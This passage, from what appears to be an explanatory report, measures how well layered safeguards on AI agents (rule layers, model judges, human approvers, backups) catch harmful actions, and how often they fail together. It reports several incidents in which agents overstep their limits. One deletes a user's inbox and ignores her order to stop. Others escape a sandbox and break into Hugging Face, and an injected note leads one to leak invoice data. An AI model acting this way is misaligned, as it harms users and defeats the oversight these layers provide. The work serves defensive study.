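About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and shared faults occurred across both universities. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute this mistake to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification.

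Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of these critics of misstating the experiment. They had limited their original conclusion to one fairly small program, and had said that using several versions may still help, though perhaps less than the multiplication suggests. In the later *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov describe dependent failure as a robust result that other experiments have reproduced, and say that the gains from diversity can still be significant.

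### Yang's test of gates for agents

Yang provides the most direct evidence on gates for AI agents. The study tested a rule layer and four model judges on 1,119 written actions, mostly commands and code. Each action was labeled with the correct verdict, which was to block 560 of them, allow 379, and warn about 180. The rule layer compares each action's text with 174 patterns. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. They did not see the descriptions that came with the actions, because many revealed the correct verdict.

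Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 harmful actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, or on 29 actions. By the formula above, the correlation is about 0.43. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time, so the second judge counts as only about 0.3 of a layer on the scale of partial credit described earlier.

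The rule layer alone missed 13.4%, more than either of these judges. Combined with one of the judges, it missed only 1.3%, or seven actions, slightly less than the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently. The rule layer caught 52 of the 59 actions that judge missed, so it counts as about 0.9 of a layer.

The tests of added layers also show that a layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to a set. Yang added rules for cloud systems to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate by a fifth. But when the layer was combined with any three judges, the extra rules caught nothing new. In the set of cloud-related actions, all four judges had already caught every additional action the new rules blocked. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions but caught a few that three judges had let through.

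Yang also built the rule layer, so an outside team should repeat the test. But the verdicts are public, and the paper lists seven conclusions that Yang withdrew after further checks.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare sets of different sizes, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the measured joint miss rate:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*),

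where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). For the two Claude judges, *g* is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 5.2%, so the result is 1.32. They provide about as much protection as one and a third independent layers.

A set of layers that completely overlap doesn't always score 1. If one layer misses 1%, the other misses 50%, and the second misses everything the first does, the joint miss rate is 1%. The second layer adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.74. Yang therefore reports a floor beside each result, which is the score the set would get if its layers overlapped as much as their miss rates allow:

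floor = ln(lowest miss rate in the set) ÷ ln(*g*).

A result means little unless it is well above its floor. In the table below, only an outright block counts as a catch, so a warning or a request for human review is a miss.

| Set of layers | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
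| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

One rule layer plus one judge did better than four judges. The last row is uncertain because it depends on only two joint misses.

Using judges from different companies gained almost nothing. Yang later tested a judge from DeepSeek on most of the actions, and its pairs with the other four judges scored only 1.26 to 1.34. *Correlated errors in large language models*, a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues that Yang cites, supports this with results from other tasks. It found that models from different companies agree on most of the cases that both get wrong. This measure differs from a joint miss rate because it leaves out how often both models are wrong.

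The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two sets used to develop it, one for tuning and the other for patching. It missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions from areas its rules did not target, such as cloud identity and databases. Even if two layers fail independently, one that misses half of all harmful actions will let through about half of those the other misses.

Yang also ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky command-line snippets from another team. The rule layer missed 77% of them and the judges missed 60% to 73%. The failures of the rule layer and each judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Mixing types of gate may therefore help less when the cases are hard for every layer.

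Yang also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges are independent. The test detected no correlation between them, but a small or unlucky sample could also produce that result. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data are consistent with a wide range of effects. A miss by one could make a miss by the other much less likely, or it could raise the odds tenfold. The results did not meet the main limit Yang had set in advance for how close to independence they had to be. The test also included no adversary who adapts to the gates, so it provides little evidence about protection against one.

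### When a gate asks for a person

The gates in this test could also send an action to a person for review. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and the other judges did it for between 2 and 17. The gate has helped to catch the action if a person then stops it, but has missed it if nobody responds and the action eventually runs. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so every result was calculated twice, once counting reviews as catches and once as misses. The percentages for pairs given earlier count them as catches.

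The choice affected five conclusions:

| Finding | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, by far the best judge | 9.8%, an ordinary judge |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions it catches that the three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
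| Multiplication-equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls all five cases reversals, though the last two look more like reductions. In every case, counting reviews as catches made the judge that requested them most often look better. The owner of the booking service should not count reviews as catches during hours when nobody is available to answer them, such as three in the morning.

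### Three questions about failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who ask whether safeguards fail together may mean any of three questions:

- Can an adversary who adapts to each safeguard separately achieve the same harms against all of them?
- Do two safeguards miss the same input?
- How much gets through when all the safeguards run together?

Two layers can both miss the same harm without missing the same input. An adversary might find one command that gets a deletion past a rule layer and another that gets it past a judge, while each gate would block the command that gets past the other. The deletion is then possible against either gate alone but not against both together. The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to failures on the same input, as does Yang's test.

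Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards around a chat model, using 100 harmful requests. When they tested whether safeguards failed on the same harms, they found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 among the fifteen pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard. Two runs of the same test with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded this by more than 0.03, which is far less than the measurement uncertainty, so these correlations don't show that the safeguards share a weakness.

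No pair of safeguards failed together detectably more often than the test itself would cause, but this does not mean the safeguards were independent. Some requests were more likely to succeed than others whatever the safeguard, and this accounted for 71% of the correlation among the fifteen pairs. On a second model it accounted for only 34%, and the results without safeguards varied too much for a useful comparison.

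In a test of whether safeguards fail on the same inputs, two had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 inputs. Safeguards that never block anything always agree, so we can't interpret a correlation without knowing how each safeguard compares with having none.

With the strongest safeguard removed, the other six together let through 57% of the harmful requests, compared with the 47% expected from testing each one separately. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so the other five helped, but less than expected. False alarms were also more common than expected. All seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 60 that at least one of them refused when tested alone. Some safeguards change the text that later ones receive, and testing them one at a time can't detect the effects.

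Gates that only allow or block an action should interact less. But an agent may respond to a block by trying something else, and a screen like the one in Claude Code's auto mode adds warnings to what the agent reads, so the owner also needs to test all the layers together.

### Shared weaknesses from training

An agent and a model judge may also share weaknesses because developers trained them in similar ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The conditions include very rapid gains in capability, models that learn early to fake good behaviour, collusion between models, and tasks that are as hard to check as to do.

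Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One uses people's ratings of a model's answers, another uses an AI model's ratings, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that the last two are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and that the first is vulnerable to all of them except collusion between models, because people give the ratings.

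Other combinations overlap less. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers alter the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. The only condition that clearly threatens both is that a model may behave well in training and badly in new situations. That condition also threatens all but one of the other techniques on the list.

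Dung and Mai argued for these conclusions but did not measure how often any technique fails. Their summary table also conflicts with their text on whether one technique is vulnerable to deception and collusion. The comparison is most useful as a list of causes of failure that layers might share. For example, if an agent's training leads it to treat an unfamiliar deletion as harmless, a judge with similar training may well make the same mistake.

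### The booking database with measured rates

The owner can now replace the assumed miss rates for two of the booking database's layers with measured ones. The owner can then divide the allowed miss rate of 0.0005 by a pair's joint miss rate to get the largest share of what the pair misses that the remaining layers may also miss.

| First two layers | Joint miss rate | What the remaining layers may miss |
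|---|---|---|
| Two judges, if they were independent | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Two judges, as measured | 5.2% | Just under 1% |
| Rule layer and one judge, as measured | 1.3% | 4% |

With two judges, a third layer would have to miss less than 1%, whereas an ordinary layer misses 10%. Adding two ordinary, independent layers would fall just short, because together they would miss 1%. With a rule layer and a judge, the same two additions would be enough, with a fair margin. The original total of four layers therefore holds only if one of the gates is a rule layer.

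The 4% is a rough figure because it is based on only seven joint misses. The true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, so the maximum acceptable miss rate for the remaining layers could be anywhere from under 2% to 10%.

The choice of rules could matter even more. A booking service's agent mostly works with cloud systems and databases, which are among the areas where the rule layer missed 52.9% of 87 actions. If the judge still missed 10.5% and the two layers were independent, both would miss 5.6%, so the rule layer would be no better than a second judge. In the test, the rule layer and a judge both missed only one to three of those 87 actions, counting actions sent for review as caught, but that was because the judges did unusually well on them. The owner should write rules for the company's own systems before relying on the rule layer.

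### A procedure for testing a set of layers

The owner can start by listing what the layers share. For the booking database, the list might look like this:

| Layer | Model | Information it depends on | Account | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | None | Text of the command | Main cloud account | Operations team |
| Model judge | Same family as the agent | Text of the command | Main cloud account | Operations team |
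| 30-day holding period | None | None | Main cloud account | Cloud provider |
| Backup at another company | None | Nightly copy of the data | Separate account | Finance director |

The rule layer and the judge overlap in three columns. A mistake by the operations team or a command whose text looks harmless could disable both. If somebody closes the main account, the holding period may disappear along with the gates. The backup shares the least, but it depends on the data, so if an agent corrupts bookings gradually, the nightly copy will contain the corrupted versions.

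Credentials also belong on the list, because a credential that can both delete the database and change a gate's settings is a common cause of failure. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using different tools, model designs and training data, and having a separate team do the testing. They also advise estimating the correlation between failures from experiments where possible, rather than assuming independence.

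The next step is to run every gate on the same harmful actions and record each result separately. If the software stops at the first block, the later gates don't check the action and the owner can't calculate the overlap. The owner should decide beforehand whether a request for review counts as a catch, and include harmless actions to measure false alarms.

The company's own records are a useful source of harmful actions to test, but they leave out any that every layer missed and nobody noticed, so someone who hasn't seen the rules should write some of the test cases. The owner should also keep these cases away from whoever improves the rules, because a rule layer can look very good on actions its author has already studied.

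The owner should log which model answered each request, because a joint miss rate measured with one model may not apply to another. In Yang's test, an older version of Claude answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to one judge, and in 36 of them the change could be seen only in the log.

After testing the gates on the same actions, the owner should run all the layers together with a working agent in a copy of the booking system. This test can reveal routes that bypass a gate, layers that change what others receive, and agents that try again after a block. It should include restoring the database from the backup.

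The owner should report the number of harmful cases along with the result. If at least one layer catches each of *n* harmful cases, the true joint miss rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, by the same rule of thumb as for accident-free tasks. In one of Yang's sets, at least one layer in every pair of rule layer and judge caught each of the 129 harmful actions, which shows only that the joint miss rate is probably below 2.3%. To support a rate of 0.0005, the owner would need about 6,000 varied harmful cases without a joint miss.

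Testing becomes impractical for much rarer failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent in software that must almost never fail.

The booking database is less demanding, and the owner can reduce the number of test cases by testing the gates and the backup separately. If the rule layer and judge jointly miss 1.3% of cases, the backup can fail in up to 4% of cases and still meet the target, and 75 practice restorations without a failure would support that rate. If the true joint miss rate is as high as 2.6%, the owner would need about 150 restorations, which would take five months if an automated restoration ran daily. This method assumes that the backup fails independently of the gates, which is easier to defend here than for two judges because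 the backup uses no model and has its own account and administrator.

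## Human approval as a control layer

Many companies require a person to approve an agent's most serious operations, regardless of the result from the software gates. In a test with more than a thousand people, participants stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, so human approval may not be the strongest layer.

### Why a person usually decides last

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. The person can then focus on cases that the rules can't settle.

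People may also have information the software lacks. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a cluster of machines, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. The user would have known which job was theirs.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's model judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Users know what they meant, so in principle they should be good at catching the actions this judge misses.

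Another argument for human approval is that someone should be accountable for the decision. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, by a product manager at Yubico, argues that companies must be able to prove which person approved a high-consequence action. Yubico sells security keys that can supply such proof, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Recording the approver's name helps a company investigate afterwards and may make the approver more careful, but it does not stop a harmful action if the approver says yes to everything.

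Approval is a gate only if software holds the action until the answer arrives. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. (Yan is not the Yang who tested gates for agents.)

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

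In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of human approval with auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study and answered the usual permission prompts in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, because only the prompt's text had changed.

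The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

If each approver has a catch rate of 13.6%, the owner would need 16 independent approvers to match one ordinary layer that misses 10%, or 45 if the catch rate is 5%.

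These figures call for caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu claiming the advantage over human reviewers some weeks before the company published its evidence. The testers also had no stake in the systems they were working on. An engineer whose own database is at risk would presumably look harder and know more about it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

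The choice of commands probably favoured the judge too. The judge's known weakness is misreading consent, and a plainly dangerous command unconnected to anything before it doesn't test that. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor timed the swap at random. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be over-represented among the late results.

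Even so, 13.6% is a poor result. Most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and recognising one shouldn't require much knowledge of the system.

### What a person adds to a model judge

A person with a low catch rate could still be useful by catching what the judge misses. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

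| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The judge missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. The person also missed 110 of those, for a joint miss rate of 10.4%. Adding a person therefore lowered the miss rate by about half a percentage point.

If the two had failed independently, the joint miss rate would have been

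86.4% × 11.0% ≈ 9.5%,

or about 100 commands. People would have caught about 16 of the judge's 116 misses, but they caught six. On the scale of partial credit used earlier, the person counts as about 0.02 of a layer when added to the judge. The judge caught 800 of the 910 commands that people approved, so it counts as about 0.9 of a layer when added to the person.

A shortfall from 16 to six would be unlikely by chance if every tester had seen a different command. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands there were. If there were only a few, one that was hard for both people and the judge could explain much of the overlap. Even if the person's misses were fully independent of the judge's, the person would have added little, because someone who misses 86% of all cases would also miss about 86% of what the judge missed.

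The study compared verdicts that people and the judge reached separately, and didn't have people review actions the judge had already screened. People who know that software has screened an action might review it less carefully, or more carefully if the screening leaves them only a few requests a week.

### Approval rates and flagged sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic's more recent count. This rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, although it is often read that way. In the earlier example of an operations agent, 980 of 1,000 proposed actions were harmless, so a perfect reviewer would have approved 98%. Nobody can estimate the miss rate from an approval rate without knowing how many of the requests were harmful.

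Users' settings are better evidence that people want to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt contained too little information.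 One prompt was for permission to run an ordinary-looking setup script, and approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

Auto mode also did better than manual approval in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

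The way the sessions were selected could explain the difference. Suppose that ten in every 10,000 sessions ended in serious harm under both arrangements, and that Anthropic's safety systems flagged all ten. If the systems flagged 160 in every 10,000 manual sessions but 420 in every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two arrangements were equally safe. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if, for instance, the judge's blocks made a session more likely to be flagged.

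Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A standing rule may have allowed some of their harmful actions without prompting anyone. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about people who read each request, though it fits the controlled test.

### Double checks of medication

Hospitals have relied on human checks for much longer than software companies have. Many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it, particularly if the drug is dangerous.

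In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose they had already calculated.

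For doses that required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did one, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have had no effect. When the check was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. People may look more carefully when they have decided that a check is worthwhile, or the nurses who asked for checks may have been more careful already. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

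Other evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single checking and 2.12 with double checking. That 29% reduction equals only about 0.15 of a layer.

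*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses in a simulation caught more errors than one but still missed many. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce, but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since hardly any of the checks researchers observed were independent.

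*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second check loses its value. Each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, and both may be short of time. The same could easily happen at the booking company if two managers had to approve a deletion and the second could see that the first had agreed. The owner should ask each manager separately, as the EU's rule on biometric matches requires, and show neither the other's answer.

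### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It matters for human approval because the approver usually depends on software to describe the action, and often on the agent that proposed it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) reviews research which found that people rarely notice when an attacker is using a compromised agent to deceive them. It also reviews findings that an interface helped people find errors in an agent's records faster but gave them false confidence, and that explanations can make people rely on a machine too much unless they also make its claims easier to check.

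These findings come from different tasks, and none includes a miss rate for people approving deletions. But they suggest that an approver shouldn't see the agent's case for the action, at least not first. Auto mode's judge doesn't see it either, and a tired engineer may be no harder to sway than a model. A green label showing that a judge found the action safe could also sway the approver.

### Rare reviews of whole plans

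The evidence against human approval mostly concerns frequent prompts about single commands. People appear to behave differently when they are asked to approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The 39% figure shows that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones, because many users probably reject a plan when they want the work done another way.

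A plan can also reveal harm that no single step would. The engineer who lost the DataTalks.Club database agreed to delete some duplicates, which sounded sensible. If he had seen a one-page plan showing that the agent would load an old state file and then delete everything listed in it, he would have been more likely to notice the danger.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some systems, such as the coding agent Devin, already ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. But most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little.

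Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It also acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. This is consistent with the test results, which show how people typically handle a stream of prompts, not how well they can handle one important decision.

Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote standing rules for whole categories of action, such as spending money, that allowed them, forbade them or required the agent to ask first.

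The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who used them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when prompted. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, so people must sometimes approve things for other reasons. They may not have minded some of these actions, which were outside the task but not necessarily harmful.

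Yan's figures also imply that people who approved each action blocked about six points more overreach than the automatic reviewer. The difference is probably within the margin of error, but it doesn't support the idea that software always does better.

The agent may also depart from an approved plan. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had set. Software therefore has to compare each later action with the approved plan and request approval again if the target or command changes.

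### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval request matters. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, with 20 people using each of four screens. Each person made twelve decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

In one scenario, a user wanted an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report and then ask to send it. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, so nothing in the request looked wrong. A reviewer could find the problem only by learning where the file's contents had come from.

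| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The better screens took about twice as long to read as the short description, so a reviewer who has to answer in ten seconds can't benefit from them.

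The facts on the last screen came from software that recorded what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a consequence it misses won't appear on the reviewer's screen.

These reviewers did far better than Anthropic's testers, but half the requests they saw were unsafe, and judging requests was their only task. An approver who sees one bad request a year will be less suspicious. Hossain and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory, so an owner can use the percentages to guide design but not as rates in a calculation.

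For the booking database, the approver's screen could show the original instruction, the exact database the agent wants to delete, and the time of its last customer booking. An approver who sees a booking from two minutes ago can refuse without knowing much about databases. The time has to come from the database itself, since a label can be wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action, so this one would also give the date of the last successful practice restoration.

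### Testing the reviewer

Like any other layer, an approver needs a measured miss rate. Suppose the rule layer and model judge jointly miss 1.3% of mistaken deletions and the backup fails in 10% of cases. To meet the allowed joint miss rate of 0.0005, the approver may miss at most

0.0005 ÷ (0.013 × 0.1) ≈ 38%

of the deletions that reach them, assuming that their misses are independent of the backup's failures. Somebody who performed like Anthropic's testers would miss 86%, and the company would lose the database more than twice as often as it can accept. A reviewer who missed 24%, as with the best of the four screens, would be good enough.

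The owner can measure an approver's miss rate with planted requests. The vendor's method changes only the text of the request, so approving it does nothing. If the approver refuses seven planted deletions in a row, their miss rate is probably below 38%, since a reviewer who missed 38% of them would refuse all seven less than 4% of the time. To claim a full layer, with a miss rate of 10% or less, the owner would need about 30 refusals in a row. At one test a month, that would take two and a half years for a single approver.

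The planted cases should resemble the ones that get past the software gates, such as a live database that somebody has labelled "old". They should also vary. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff looked for planted errors in a simulated drug round and caught or avoided a median of six out of eight. An average score would have hidden that only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy and that the median participant carried out just one of the seven steps in the double check.

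Frequent tests can distort the result, because an approver who expects one every day will be more alert than usual. If the agent proposes about one legitimate deletion a week, even a monthly test makes roughly one request in five fake, far above the share of real requests that are mistakes. The owner could make the tests less conspicuous by having the same approvers review other rare and serious operations, such as changes to payment accounts.

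The approver also needs the authority to refuse and enough time to review each request. The software has to block every request until somebody has read and approved it, even if it arrives at three in the morning. If an approver misses several deletions planted as a test, the owner should stop counting the approval as a control layer until changing the screen, the workload or the approver has improved the result.

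## What added layers cost in delay and money

A gate that holds an action until it reaches a verdict makes the agent wait. If several checks run one after another, the average wait per action is the sum, over all the checks, of

time the check takes × share of actions that reach it.

Suppose a quick filter takes 0.1 seconds and checks every action the operations agent proposes. A slower check takes 3 seconds but runs only on the 8.5% of actions that the filter flags. The average delay is 0.1 + 3 × 0.085, or about 0.36 seconds. If 1% of all actions also go to a person who takes ten minutes to answer, the human reviews add 600 × 0.01 = 6 seconds to the average, far more than both software checks together.

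Over 500 actions, the software checks take about three minutes and the five human reviews take 50 minutes. Making the filter twice as fast would save 0.05 seconds per action, while sending half as many requests to people would save three seconds per action. The average holds only when someone is available to answer. A request that arrives at 3 a.m. and waits until 8 a.m. takes five hours, and the booking service may be down that whole time.

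OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a gate similar to auto mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to a model judge, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody.

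If a person took 30 seconds over each of the 720 actions, manual approval would add about 2.2 seconds to the average action. A judge that took 3 seconds would add 0.2 seconds. These times are illustrative, because the post lists added delay among the things OpenAI tracks but gives no figure. Using the judge to save time reduces safety, since it caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. It also did not check what happened inside the sandbox.

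A sequence of checks is fast when the slow ones read few actions. But a check that reads only the actions an earlier check flagged can't catch the ones that check missed, so it doesn't add a control layer. To get a second layer in the first example, the owner would have to run the 3-second check on every action. The average software delay would rise from 0.36 to 3.1 seconds per action, or from 3 to 26 minutes over 500 actions.

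The owner can avoid most of this delay by adding the second layer only to operations with a large blast radius. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' agents, a 3-second check on each of them adds 0.024 seconds to the average delay per action. A ten-minute human review of each would add 4.8 seconds.

### Checks that run alongside the agent

Another way to save time is to let the agent carry on while a check runs. If the model takes 5 seconds to write its next request, a 3-second check on its last action adds no delay. If the action fails the check, the software stops the agent and somebody undoes the action.

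This works only for reversible actions. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the gate has to finish before the action begins.

The check can still start early. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard for chatbots that reads a model's answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off partway, so users don't have to wait for a check at the end. A gate around an agent could likewise read a tool call as the model writes it, then hold the finished call until the check is complete. This would shorten the delay while still letting the gate block the call.

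OpenAI has used slower parallel checks on its own coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that one version of OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended, and that a shorter delay might eventually allow checks before an action runs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how a model reached the live internet during training in September 2026. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. This was soon enough to investigate the incident, but too late to stop the model from sending something out in the first minute.

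The same delay matters much less when harm develops slowly. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, through its newer monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The replay was a favourable test because the system's builders knew what had happened, but even an alert many hours later would have come before the break-in.

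For the booking service, the owner could run checks in parallel with log reads and edits to version-controlled files. Deletions, payments and anything that sends data outside the company should wait for the check's result.

### The trade between false alarms and misses

A gate adds delay and also blocks some harmless work. Anthropic divided auto mode's judge into two stages largely to block less harmless work without paying for careful reasoning about every action. Anthropic gives both stages the same text except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation.

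The first two columns of figures in this table are Anthropic's measurements. The last two apply them to an imagined 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms in 10,000 actions | Harmful actions missed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 849 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 40 | 1.7 |

Adding the second stage removes about 800 false alarms and lets through about one more harmful action. If a false alarm costs $5 of somebody's time, the second stage saves about $4,000, so it is worthwhile if the average missed action does less damage than that. Most mistakes in a coding session probably do, but deleting the booking database certainly does not.

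The owner could therefore use both stages for ordinary commands and treat the first stage's verdict as final for deletions. The false alarm rate for deletions might then be 8.5% or higher, but at 8.5%, an agent that proposes 50 legitimate deletions a year would be wrongly blocked only about four times.

The test included only 52 harmful actions, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The false alarm rates are more precise because Anthropic measured them on 10,000 real tool calls.

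### How false alarms add up

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but an agent on a long job may take hundreds of actions. The chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − (1 − false alarm rate)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of harmless actions that the gate checks. For 500 actions at 0.4%, this is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 86%, with an average of two wrong blocks. With the first stage alone, the average would be more than 42.

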